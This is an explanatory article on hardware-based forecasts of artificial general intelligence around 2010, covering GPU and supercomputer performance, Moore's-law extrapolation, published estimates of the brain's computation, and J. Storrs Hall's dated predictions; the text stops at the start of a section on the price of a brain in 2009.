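# Hardware-based arguments for near-term artificial general intelligence around 2010

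## The argument and its arithmetic

Around 2010, some people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the range of intellectual tasks a person can, argued that the hardware for it already existed or soon would. Desktop computers with graphics chips could do trillions of calculations per second, and the largest supercomputers could do more than a quadrillion. Several published estimates of the human brain's computing power fell in or near that range. If those estimates were right, human-level AI might be years rather than generations away.

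The reasoning was already in print by 1998. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's capacity at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the general method, which was to estimate the brain's capacity, extrapolate the growth of computing power, and calculate how many years computers would take to reach that capacity. About a decade later, new hardware suddenly seemed to bring the date forward by ten years or more.

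### People and venues

The field's institutions were new. The first AGI conference, AGI-08, drew more than 130 people to Memphis in March 2008. Its organisers accepted 49 of 66 papers, and within two months they also had a journal.

Much of the discussion of hardware took place elsewhere, on the AGI mailing list and on SL4, an older list about the technological singularity (the idea that machines smarter than people would transform the world abruptly). Members of both lists reacted quickly to hardware news. In June 2008, within days of the announcement of a record-breaking IBM machine, Porter (2008), in *IBM, Los Alamos scientists claim fastest computer*, argued with another regular, Matt Mahoney, over whether such computers had the right balance of processing power, memory and bandwidth for AGI.

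The rest appeared on blogs. LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, shared many readers with the singularity discussions. The mailing-list post *everything-list and the Singularity*, for example, directed subscribers of a philosophical list to both. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall wrote about AI on the blog of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit best known for its interest in nanotechnology. In *HEPP*, a 2009 post there, Hall said that the advance of graphics chips had overtaken a forecast he had made only two years before. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, kept a personal blog with an annual review of predictions. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore".

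These people were not a school, and they did not all read one another. Legg told a commenter that few AGI researchers spent time arguing online, and that most of those Legg knew avoided the term AGI in their papers for fear of looking like cranks. Legg did not read the AGI list and called the people on it "a very particular subset of the area". So a calculation from the list is evidence of what its author thought and little more.

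### The machines

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that computes images. It can calculate most of an image's millions of pixels independently, using the same short program. Chip designers could therefore fill a GPU with hundreds of simple arithmetic units that do the same operation on different data at once. A central processing unit (CPU) is designed to run one long, unpredictable sequence of instructions quickly, so it uses much of its silicon for control circuits and fast local memory. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for scientific use, says in its programming guide that the GPU devotes more transistors to data processing than a CPU does.

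GPUs had much higher raw throughput than CPUs. Owens, Houston and colleagues wrote in *GPU Computing* that the GPU's peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth "substantially outpaces its CPU counterpart". In lecture slides for a Carnegie Mellon course, Fatahalian (2011) compared a quad-core Intel CPU at about 100 gigaflops with an AMD graphics chip at about 2.7 teraflops. (A gigaflop is 10^9 floating-point operations per second, a teraflop 10^12 and a petaflop 10^15.) The GPU had three times as many transistors and 27 times the peak arithmetic rate. However, a program benefits only if it can be split into thousands of similar pieces. The arithmetic in neural networks can be split this way, which is one reason people interested in brains took notice of GPUs.

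GPUs were also already widespread. NVIDIA had released CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs in C, and in its *CUDA Tutorial* (2008) reported over 85 million CUDA-capable chips in use since November 2006. It priced an entry-level 500-gigaflop developer's kit at about $200.

People who wanted more than a graphics card could buy a turnkey supercomputer, a parallel machine sold ready to run. The best known was the Tesla Personal Supercomputer of late 2008. NVIDIA's datasheet (2008) advertised four GPUs with 960 cores in total, "nearly 4 teraflops", a price under $10,000 and power from an office wall socket. It also claimed computations 250 times faster than on an ordinary PC. The teraflops figure was for single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic. In double precision, which much scientific work needs, each GPU's speed dropped from 933 gigaflops to 78.

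On the AGI list, Porter (2008), in *What sort of hardware $33K and $850K buys today*, priced conventional Dell servers rather than GPUs for teams working with OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. About $33,000 bought one machine with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. About $850,000 bought 24 of these machines and a fast network, for a total of 384 cores and 3 terabytes of memory. Porter thought the larger system could store roughly as much as a rat's brain but would process it far more slowly, and considered both systems good testbeds.

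The national laboratories had the fastest machines. TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard linear algebra problem. Its *June 2008* (2008) announced the first petaflop system, Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos and which reached 1.026 petaflops. Roadrunner cost around $130 million and used 12,960 chips of a type first designed for the PlayStation, according to Redmond Magazine's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance*. Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, overtook it in November 2009 with 1.759 petaflops, according to the University of Tennessee's *Fastest Supercomputer in the World is Devoted to Solving its Problems* (2009).

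Machines with GPUs then reached the top of the ranking. China's Tianhe-1A, which had 7,168 GPUs, took first place in November 2010 at 2.57 petaflops, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) listed seven petaflop machines and 28 systems with GPU technology. Two years later, TOP500's *November 2012* (2012) put Titan first at 17.59 petaflops. Titan had one GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes and a theoretical peak above 27 petaflops, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012*. The peak is what the machine could reach if every unit were busy all the time, while the 17.59 petaflops is sustained performance, which is what a real program gets.

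### The formula

Suppose that the computing power a given budget buys doubles at a steady interval. Then the wait until it matches the brain is:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(brain-equivalent compute ÷ compute now available)

Brain-equivalent compute is the number of operations per second that somebody assumes is enough to do what a human brain does. The logarithm to base 2 counts how many doublings separate the two figures. The compute now available is itself a product:

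compute now available = rate of one machine × speed-up factor × number of machines

The speed-up factor is how many times faster a program runs on new hardware than on a stated older baseline. Few people wrote the formula in this form, but it fits most of the calculations from the period.

In an invented example with round numbers, the brain needs 10^16 operations per second, a PC delivers 10^11, and hardware performance doubles every 18 months. The PC falls short by a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, so the wait is about 25 years. If someone moves the program to a GPU and claims that it runs 100 times faster, the shortfall drops to a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and the wait drops to 15 years. A cluster of 1,000 of these machines would then make up the remaining shortfall with no wait.

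The first and last dates are a quarter of a century apart, although the assumptions about the brain and AI are the same. The difference comes from two multiplications, one by a figure from a benchmark and the other by a figure from a purchase order.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so every factor of ten shifts the date by the same number of years wherever it enters. Ten times as many machines, a tenfold speed-up and a brain estimate ten times lower each bring the date forward by 3.32 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling. Bostrom made the same observation in a footnote, where raising the brain estimate tenfold added "three to five years" to the later of two dates. Three tenfold errors in the same direction shift the date by fifteen years, enough to turn a forecast for the 2020s into a claim about the present, so the method is less robust than the five-year effect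 of a single error suggests.

### Moore's law and the doubling time

The doubling time came from Moore's law, which had more than one version. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Both statements concern components on a chip, but forecasters wanted to know how much computing power a fixed sum buys, and Bostrom proposed using the term "Moore's law" for that quantity instead. Moravec's data on computing power per dollar suggested that its doubling time had shrunk from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

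Hall avoided doublings by rating everything in powers of ten: the brain 16, a top-end PC of 2007 about 11, and progress of 2.5 per decade at the same price. The gap of 5 takes two decades to close, hence Hall's date in the late 2020s. A rate of 2.5 per decade is a doubling about every 14 months. The choice matters a good deal over a gap that wide:

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Years per factor of ten | Wait for a 100,000-fold gap |
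|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,000-fold | 3.3 | 17 years |
| 14 months (Hall's rate) | 320-fold | 4.0 | 20 years |
| 18 months | 100-fold | 5.0 | 25 years |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 6.6 | 33 years |

The formula also holds only if the doubling time stays constant throughout the wait. In 1998, Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond the next fifteen years. Legg was more confident at the end of 2009, when he expected the fastest supercomputers to keep improving at roughly their previous pace and reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020.

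The forecast also depends on whose computer is counted. Moravec noted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, but thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He therefore dated the arrival of humanlike machines by what $1,000 would buy. Bostrom used the best machine in the world and allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get something similar. In practice, the "number of machines" in the formula depends on the budget. A thousand machines at NVIDIA's 2008 price would have cost about $10 million, far less than Roadrunner but far more than most AGI projects could afford.

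Mahoney instead estimated how many machines a brain would require. Mahoney divided the brain into a million one-cubic-millimetre cubes, allowed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second for each, and arrived at a million ordinary processors or "a few hundred Jaguars". Luke (2009) quoted the post containing this estimate in a reply on SL4, *The Jaguar Supercomputer*.

### Counting the GPU twice

A speed-up factor means little without its baseline. A keynote by NVIDIA (2008) compared a $2,000 CPU server running at 0.07 teraflops with an $8,000 GPU unit running at 4 teraflops. The GPU unit's peak rate is 57 times higher per machine and 14 times higher per dollar. Fatahalian's chips differ by a factor of 27, and the datasheet's factor is 250. At an 18-month doubling time, the difference between 14 and 250 amounts to about six years of progress, leaving aside whether real programs achieved such gains.

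It is also easy to count the same gain twice, most obviously by starting with a GPU's own rate and then applying the speed-up as well. NVIDIA's deskside box already gets its nearly 4 × 10^12 FLOPS from GPUs. Multiplying that by 100 for "GPU acceleration" raises the figure to 4 × 10^14 and cuts ten years from the estimated wait, although the hardware is the same.

Double counting is harder to spot when it involves the trend. If Moore's law means growth in computing power per dollar, it covers whatever engineers do to sustain that growth, which by 2008 included moving work from CPUs to GPUs. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, or ten years of the trend at 18 months per doubling. A forecaster who takes the whole gain today and then extends the trend from the higher level at its old rate counts those ten years twice. In the invented example, correcting this would move the answer from 15 years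 back to 25, unless there was reason to think that GPUs had lifted computing above its trend rather than kept it on trend.

The same mistake is possible with the supercomputer rankings. The top speed rose 17-fold in the 53 months from Roadrunner to Titan, doubling about every 13 months, and part of that rise came from GPUs. A 13-month doubling time therefore already includes some of the GPU gain, and adding the full gain as a separate speed-up would count that part twice.

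### From enough hardware to AGI

The formula gives the date when a machine will perform as many operations per second as a brain is estimated to perform. Turning that into a date for AGI requires a further premise, that the software already exists or will follow soon after the hardware. When the calculated wait is zero or less, the forecast depends entirely on this premise. This situation is usually called a hardware overhang, in which enough hardware for AGI is already cheap and only the software is missing.

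Writers often left the step unstated, but some addressed it. Moravec argued that AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Legg thought the main question was now whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and that more computing power would help with the search and make inefficient algorithms tolerable. Mahoney ended the Jaguar calculation by saying that writing the software and obtaining the training data was a different problem.

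A 2002 exchange on a mailing list for people who build computer clusters contains the whole argument in brief. According to a forwarded message, human-level AI would need 100 teraflops, which then cost $39.7 million. Such a machine would pay for itself at $3 million, since it could replace a professional who cost $120,000 a year and work five times as many hours for five years. Reaching that price would take "about 3.5 doublings", or about four years. The physicist Brown (2002), in *Hardware Progress*, replied that it must be "time to start working on the software", and that this might take a lot more than four years.

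## Estimates of how much computation the brain performs

In 2010 nobody could measure how much computation a brain performs, so forecasters had to infer it from anatomy or from comparisons with existing programs, and they reached very different figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* surveys published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS, and says that some do not seem credible. The best-known estimates lie between 10^14 and 10^18. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would take 20 years to grow from the bottom of even that narrower range to the top.

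The estimates rely on some of the same anatomical facts. The human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons connect. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre to its synapses with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to send a spike of its own.

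### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain, and Moravec took each one to signal an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seemed to process about ten of these million-point images per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to:

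100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is low partly because it assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used an empirical relationship between instructions and floating-point operations to convert the estimate to about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS.

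The method assumes that the retina is typical of the brain and only detects edges and movement. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed this and other methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. The report's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), points out that the retina also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Some neural networks predict the retina's output better than simpler models do, but running them for the whole retina would take perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOPS, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers, and noted that such networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

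The factor of 100,000, which is a ratio of volumes, is no more certain. Moravec's own figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the estimate to 10^12. Carlsmith found that ratios based on mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use ranged from 10^3 to 10^6. Combining these ratios with the two kinds of retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^20 for the whole brain.

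Moravec used chess to check his estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that processed chess moves about as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could have. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal, the estimate is consistent with their match if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's capacity to chess, which Moravec found plausible.

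But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain performed 10^16 operations per second, the fraction would be about one in 3,000, which seems no less plausible, since the brain did not evolve to play chess. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) added that hardly anyone besides Kasparov could manage a thirtieth. Weaker players have brains of much the same size, so differences in the fraction have to explain all the differences in skill. The match is therefore compatible with the retina estimate, but also with much higher ones.

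In 2009 Moravec kept his estimate of the brain's computation but moved the date when computers would match it from the 2020s to between 2029 and 2039. In a passage that Grace quotes, he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS, said that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, and expected that closing the gap would take another "20 or 30 years". The gap was a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so this implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months, compared with 12 months in the 1998 essay. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown. She also thought that somebody would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million, without waiting for it to cost $1,000, and this alone brings the date forward by more than a decade.

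### Counting synaptic events

Many other estimates count the spikes that arrive at synapses. In round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses per neuron × 100 spikes per second = 10^17 events per second

If each event counts as one operation, the brain performs 10^17 operations per second. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the brain is computing.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation*, collected several estimates. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16. Dix assumed a tenth as many neurons and got 10^16. In a 1998 essay, Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17. In 1996 Malickas assumed 100 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 100 to 1,000 signals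 per second, and got 10^15 to 10^18. Three of these four answers fall within a factor of ten of one another, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because they all multiply slightly different guesses at the same few quantities.

The firing rate is the most uncertain input. Neurons can fire 100 or more times a second, but the calculation uses the average over the whole brain, including neurons that are nearly silent. Carlsmith considered an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second most plausible, and noted that many earlier estimates had assumed more. Lowering the assumed rate from 100 spikes per second to 1 reduces the estimate from 10^17 to 10^15, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces the estimate to 10^14. The change from 100 to 1 brings the forecast date forward by 6.6 doublings, or ten years.

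It is also unclear whether each event should count as one operation. A simple model multiplies the spike by the strength of the synapse and adds the result to a running total, which takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the effect on the receiving neuron is more complicated. The count could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and many do similar things, so a program might be able to treat groups of them as one unit. Similarly, counting the simple logical steps in a computer chip would greatly overstate its FLOPS, because each floating-point operation consists of many such steps.

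### Copying the biology

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to run a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. The answer depends on how much biological detail the model has to include, so they made a separate estimate for each level of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update one part and by the number of updates per second.

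| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical state along each neuron | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
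| Concentrations of metabolites | 10^18 values | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |

The earlier of the two years follows the price trend for supercomputers, where a dollar bought ten times as much every 3.7 years. The later one follows ordinary computers, at 6.4 years per factor of ten. According to AI Impacts, participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible. (The inputs for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19, but Sandberg and Bostrom printed 10^18, and later writers have used the printed figure.)

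The spiking-neuron estimate is about a thousand times higher than a synapse count with one spike per second, although both describe networks of neurons that exchange spikes. The main reason is how often the program has to do something at each synapse. The emulation estimate updates every connection a thousand times per second whether or not a spike arrives. A synapse count charges only for arriving spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves cited a formula for simulators that do the latter:

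operations per second ≈ (cost of updating a neuron × N ÷ dt) + (cost of delivering a spike × F × N × p)

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. With 10^11 neurons, steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, both terms contain 10^15 events per second. The total depends on how complex the neuron model is. A reduced model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich requires 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, while the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, require 1,200. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 1.3 × 10^15 and 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS, respectively. These figures exclude any computation in the branches of the cell.

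The higher levels matter for AGI only if a program has to copy biological detail to be intelligent. Sandberg and Bostrom did not need that assumption because their goal was to copy the brain. They regarded the required level as an open question, and concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of the neurons' electrical state were enough. In a footnote, they mentioned a debate over whether to price consumer GPUs at about $0.20 per gigaflop, and wrote that emulation would gain several orders of magnitude if it could run on such hardware.

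### Dettmers's estimate and the replies

In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that most of these figures were far too low. He wrote that Kurzweil's forecast relied on outdated neuroscience and treated the neuron as a simple switch. Experiments had since found that dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, generate their own spikes and process information before it reaches the cell body. Dettmers therefore compared a single neuron to a small convolutional neural network, which slides learned filters across its input.

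This comparison led to an estimate of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOPS. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, broke the calculation down as follows:

8.6 × 10^10 neurons × 200 spikes per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 × 50 dendritic branches × 5 time steps)

The first three numbers (neurons, spikes and synapses) multiply to 1.7 × 10^17, which is an ordinary synapse-count estimate. The remaining factors raise it more than 6,000-fold. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out learning, the chemistry inside synapses, changes in gene activity, and the brain's many non-neuronal cells.

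Byrnes objected to the multiplication, which requires a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although most synapses are not on that branch or even on the same dendrite. A program could first process each synapse and then combine the results branch by branch, so the operations for synapses and branches should be added, not multiplied. The two factors of five for time are also unnecessary if the program keeps a running state for each neuron and updates it, as simulations normally do. And most synapses have received no spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Altogether, Byrnes thought the estimate was about 50,000 times too high, and in a note from December 2025 he was more confident of this than ever. He asked readers not to treat 10^21 divided by 50,000 as his own estimate, since he had only shown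 that one calculation was wrong.

A commenter on the same post argued more generally that to show AGI is out of reach, Dettmers needed the least computation that could produce intelligence, but a simulation of the brain gives an amount that would be enough. Programmers might find shortcuts that evolution did not. Dettmers had anticipated this argument and thought it naive, because evolution had ruthlessly optimised the brain for the energy available and nobody understood how it learned. That is a reason to doubt that shortcuts will be easy to find, but it does not rule them out, and a data centre is not limited to the energy available to an animal.

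The estimate is also less pessimistic than the conclusion Dettmers drew from it, that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. He estimated that the fastest computer of 2013 delivered 0.58 × 10^15 FLOPS on practical problems. Reaching 10^21 would take about 21 doublings, or about 31 years at 18 months each. His conclusion therefore depended on a second argument, that useful computing power would grow much more slowly than before. About five years later, posting as tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers" and cited limits on the size of components, the removal of heat and the speed of light. He returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. The dispute is also partly about definitions. He defined AGI as never making silly mistakes, and under a looser definition he largely agreed with a colleague's more ordinary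 forecast.

### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith relied mostly on a refined synapse count. He multiplied 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second by 1 to 100 operations per event, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS. That range also covers a fairly elaborate model of each neuron, up to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a cell without separate branches. He guessed that learning would fit within the same range and that other signalling in the brain, such as hormones and electric fields, would add little, because most of it is slower or less precise than spikes.

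He then compared the result with estimates from artificial vision. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, needs about 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise ten images per second, and at that rate the program would need 10^10 operations per second. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumed that matching human performance would take 100 times as much, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^12 by the fraction of the brain this implies gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS. Other assumptions gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith described the inputs as "very made-up", so the agreement with the synapse count should not carry much weight, though a visual system that needed 10^21 FLOPS would be hard to reconcile with these results.

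Physics gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary floating-point operations per second. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, since the brain may not work through operations of that kind, but several of the experts were confident that it would need far less. Dettmers's estimate is within a factor of seven of the limit.

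Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOPS is necessary. He acknowledged that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates. He also thought it generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is necessary. These probabilities are his own judgment, as neuroscientists had no consensus on the question.

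### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the question. *More than MACs* (2025) uses average firing rates to estimate that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. At 20 watts, this would be 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second, in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 86 petaflops to 1.72 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 FLOPS). The calculation multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second. That firing rate is a neuron's physical maximum, comparable to a computer's peak performance, and almost no neuron sustains it. With an average of one spike per second, the same calculation would give roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOPS.

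*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 FLOPS as a convention, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, because the question has "no canonical answer". In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) still list which biological details a faithful model needs as a central unresolved question, 17 years after the original roadmap. The choice between 10^15 and 10^22 for emulating a brain therefore remains about as open as it was in 2008. Lower estimates of the computation needed only to match the brain's abilities are better supported than they were then, mainly because of the lower firing rates.

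### Running a program and producing one

All of these figures are estimates of how fast a finished program would have to run. Carlsmith compared making such estimates to counting the bricks in an existing bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge of that kind, but not whether fewer would suffice or how to build one.

Training a machine-learning program can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, which needs about 10^10 operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like program might therefore be far too slow to train one in a reasonable time. The brain estimates don't include the amount of computation or data needed for training.

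Copying a brain avoids the training but requires a detailed record of the brain. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Processing power was not the obstacle to simulating the worm, because any modern computer could run a network of that size. Yet as Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce specific behaviours, and say that brain models remain severely short of data.

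### The estimates as dates

The table converts the estimates into dates using the formula from the previous section and a doubling time of 18 months. The third column compares each estimate with the 10^16 used in that section's invented example. The fourth extrapolates from Roadrunner's 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 to when the world's fastest computer would reach the estimate at that pace. It treats instructions, synaptic events and FLOPS as equivalent, as most forecasters did.

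| Estimate | Operations per second | Shift in date | Fastest computer reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 10 years earlier | before 2008 |
| Synapse count, 1 spike per second | 10^15 | 5 years earlier | 2008 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 5 years earlier | 2008 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | none | 2013 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | 1.5 years later | 2014 |
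| Synapse count, 100 spikes per second | 10^17 | 5 years later | 2018 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10 years later | 2023 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 25 years later | 2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical state | 10^22 | 30 years later | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolites | 10^25 | 45 years later | 2058 |

In 2010, people who accepted the same published benchmarks could conclude that the hardware had existed for years or that it was half a century away, depending on their estimate of the brain's computation. Some forecasters, including Hall, repeated the calculation with several estimates instead of choosing one. AI Impacts also used a different unit, traversed edges per second, which measures communication rather than arithmetic.

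Grace converted the range of estimates into dollars. At 2015 prices, an hour of brain-equivalent computing cost about $3 on Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, $1,000 at 10^16 FLOPS and $1 trillion at 10^25 FLOPS. She pointed out that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, machines should already have been replacing people at $3 an hour. They were not, so either the estimate was too low or software was a large part of the problem.

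## Forecasts that used GPU and supercomputer figures

J. Storrs Hall published four versions of the hardware calculation between 2006 and 2009, each with different inputs. Only the last two include GPUs, but Hall had already concluded in the first that hardware was good enough for one kind of AI.

### Hall's ratings

The 2006 version of Hall's *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* came out some months before the first CUDA-capable chips. Hall assumed that matching the brain would take between 10 and 10,000 teraops (trillions of operations per second). The top of this range was Kurzweil's figure for simulating the brain in some detail. For the bottom, Hall assumed, as Moravec did, that efficient programs could do the same work with much less computing power. Hall expected $1,000 to buy 1 teraop in 2010 and a thousand times more with each following decade. On that trend, $1,000 would buy 10 teraops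 around 2013 and 10,000 around 2023.

Hall then argued that $1,000 was the wrong budget, because a machine that made good decisions would be worth at least $1 million to a corporation. A million dollars had bought 1 teraop in 2000 and, on the same trend, would buy about 60 in 2006, enough for the lower estimates. Hall therefore called AI built on efficient algorithms "viable now" and wrote, "We only need to know how to program it." At Hall's rate of progress, a budget a thousand times larger brings the date forward by ten years, so this conclusion depended more on the larger budget than on new hardware.

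The second version is from Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, which he quoted at length in the Foresight Institute post of May 2009. It uses the power-of-ten ratings, which give 3.7 to ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, 5.5 to an early Macintosh, and about minus two to a person with pencil and paper. For the brain, Hall multiplied the usual synapse count by 100 spikes per second and got 17. He lowered this to 16 because the inputs were upper limits and the brain does not always run at full capacity.

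Hall called the result of 16 a "Kurzweil HEPP", for human-equivalent processing power. A "Moravec HEPP" was 13.5, the average of two figures from Moravec's books. The third value honoured Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who kept insisting that existing computers were adequate. Hall set it at 11, the rating of a top-end PC. The wait for adequate hardware is therefore zero by definition, and the value reflects Minsky's opinion rather than an estimate of the brain's processing power.

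| View of the brain | Rating | Gap to a 2007 PC | Wait at 2.5 per decade | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 16 | 5 | 20 years | 2027 |
| Moravec | 13.5 | 2.5 | 10 years | 2017 |
| Minsky | 11 | 0 | none | 2007 |

Hall's best guess was the Moravec figure, and he had expected a $1,000 machine of that power around 2020, while the table gives 2017. At Hall's rate, the price of a given amount of computing power falls by a factor of 5.6 in three years, so the two dates agree if a top-end PC cost between $5,000 and $6,000 in 2007.

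By May 2009, graphics cards offered "a couple of teraflops" for roughly $500. Hall wrote that this put a Moravec-level machine within reach of a hobbyist, but did not show the calculation. Such a machine, rated 13.5, needs 31.6 teraflops. At 2 teraflops per card, that takes 16 cards, which would cost about $8,000, excluding the computers to house them. NVIDIA's deskside supercomputer held four GPUs, so 16 cards would fill about four of those machines.

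The $1,000 machine was still a few years off. For $1,000, a buyer could get two cards with a combined 4 teraflops, a rating of 12.6. Closing the remaining gap of 0.9 would take 3.6 years at Hall's rate, which moves the date from around 2020 to around the end of 2012. Hall replaced the PC's speed with the card's instead of multiplying the two, so he didn't count the GPU twice. But 2 teraflops is the card's peak speed. If a real program reached a tenth of that, the hobbyist would need 160 cards, at $80,000, and the $1,000 machine would arrive around the end of 2016. Hall limited his claim to "the raw MIPS".

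### The price of a brain in 2009

Some weeks earlier, Hall had given a much higher price in *Early retirement — how soon?*, a Foresight Institute post from late March or April 2009. The post is a sequel to *Early Retirement* (2009), which Hall wrote the week after the AGI-09 conference in March. It quotes Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (2009), which is dated 23 March and had just gone online. In the Foresight Institute's archive, the post comes just before Hall's comment on a robot scientist that the journal *Science* covered that April.

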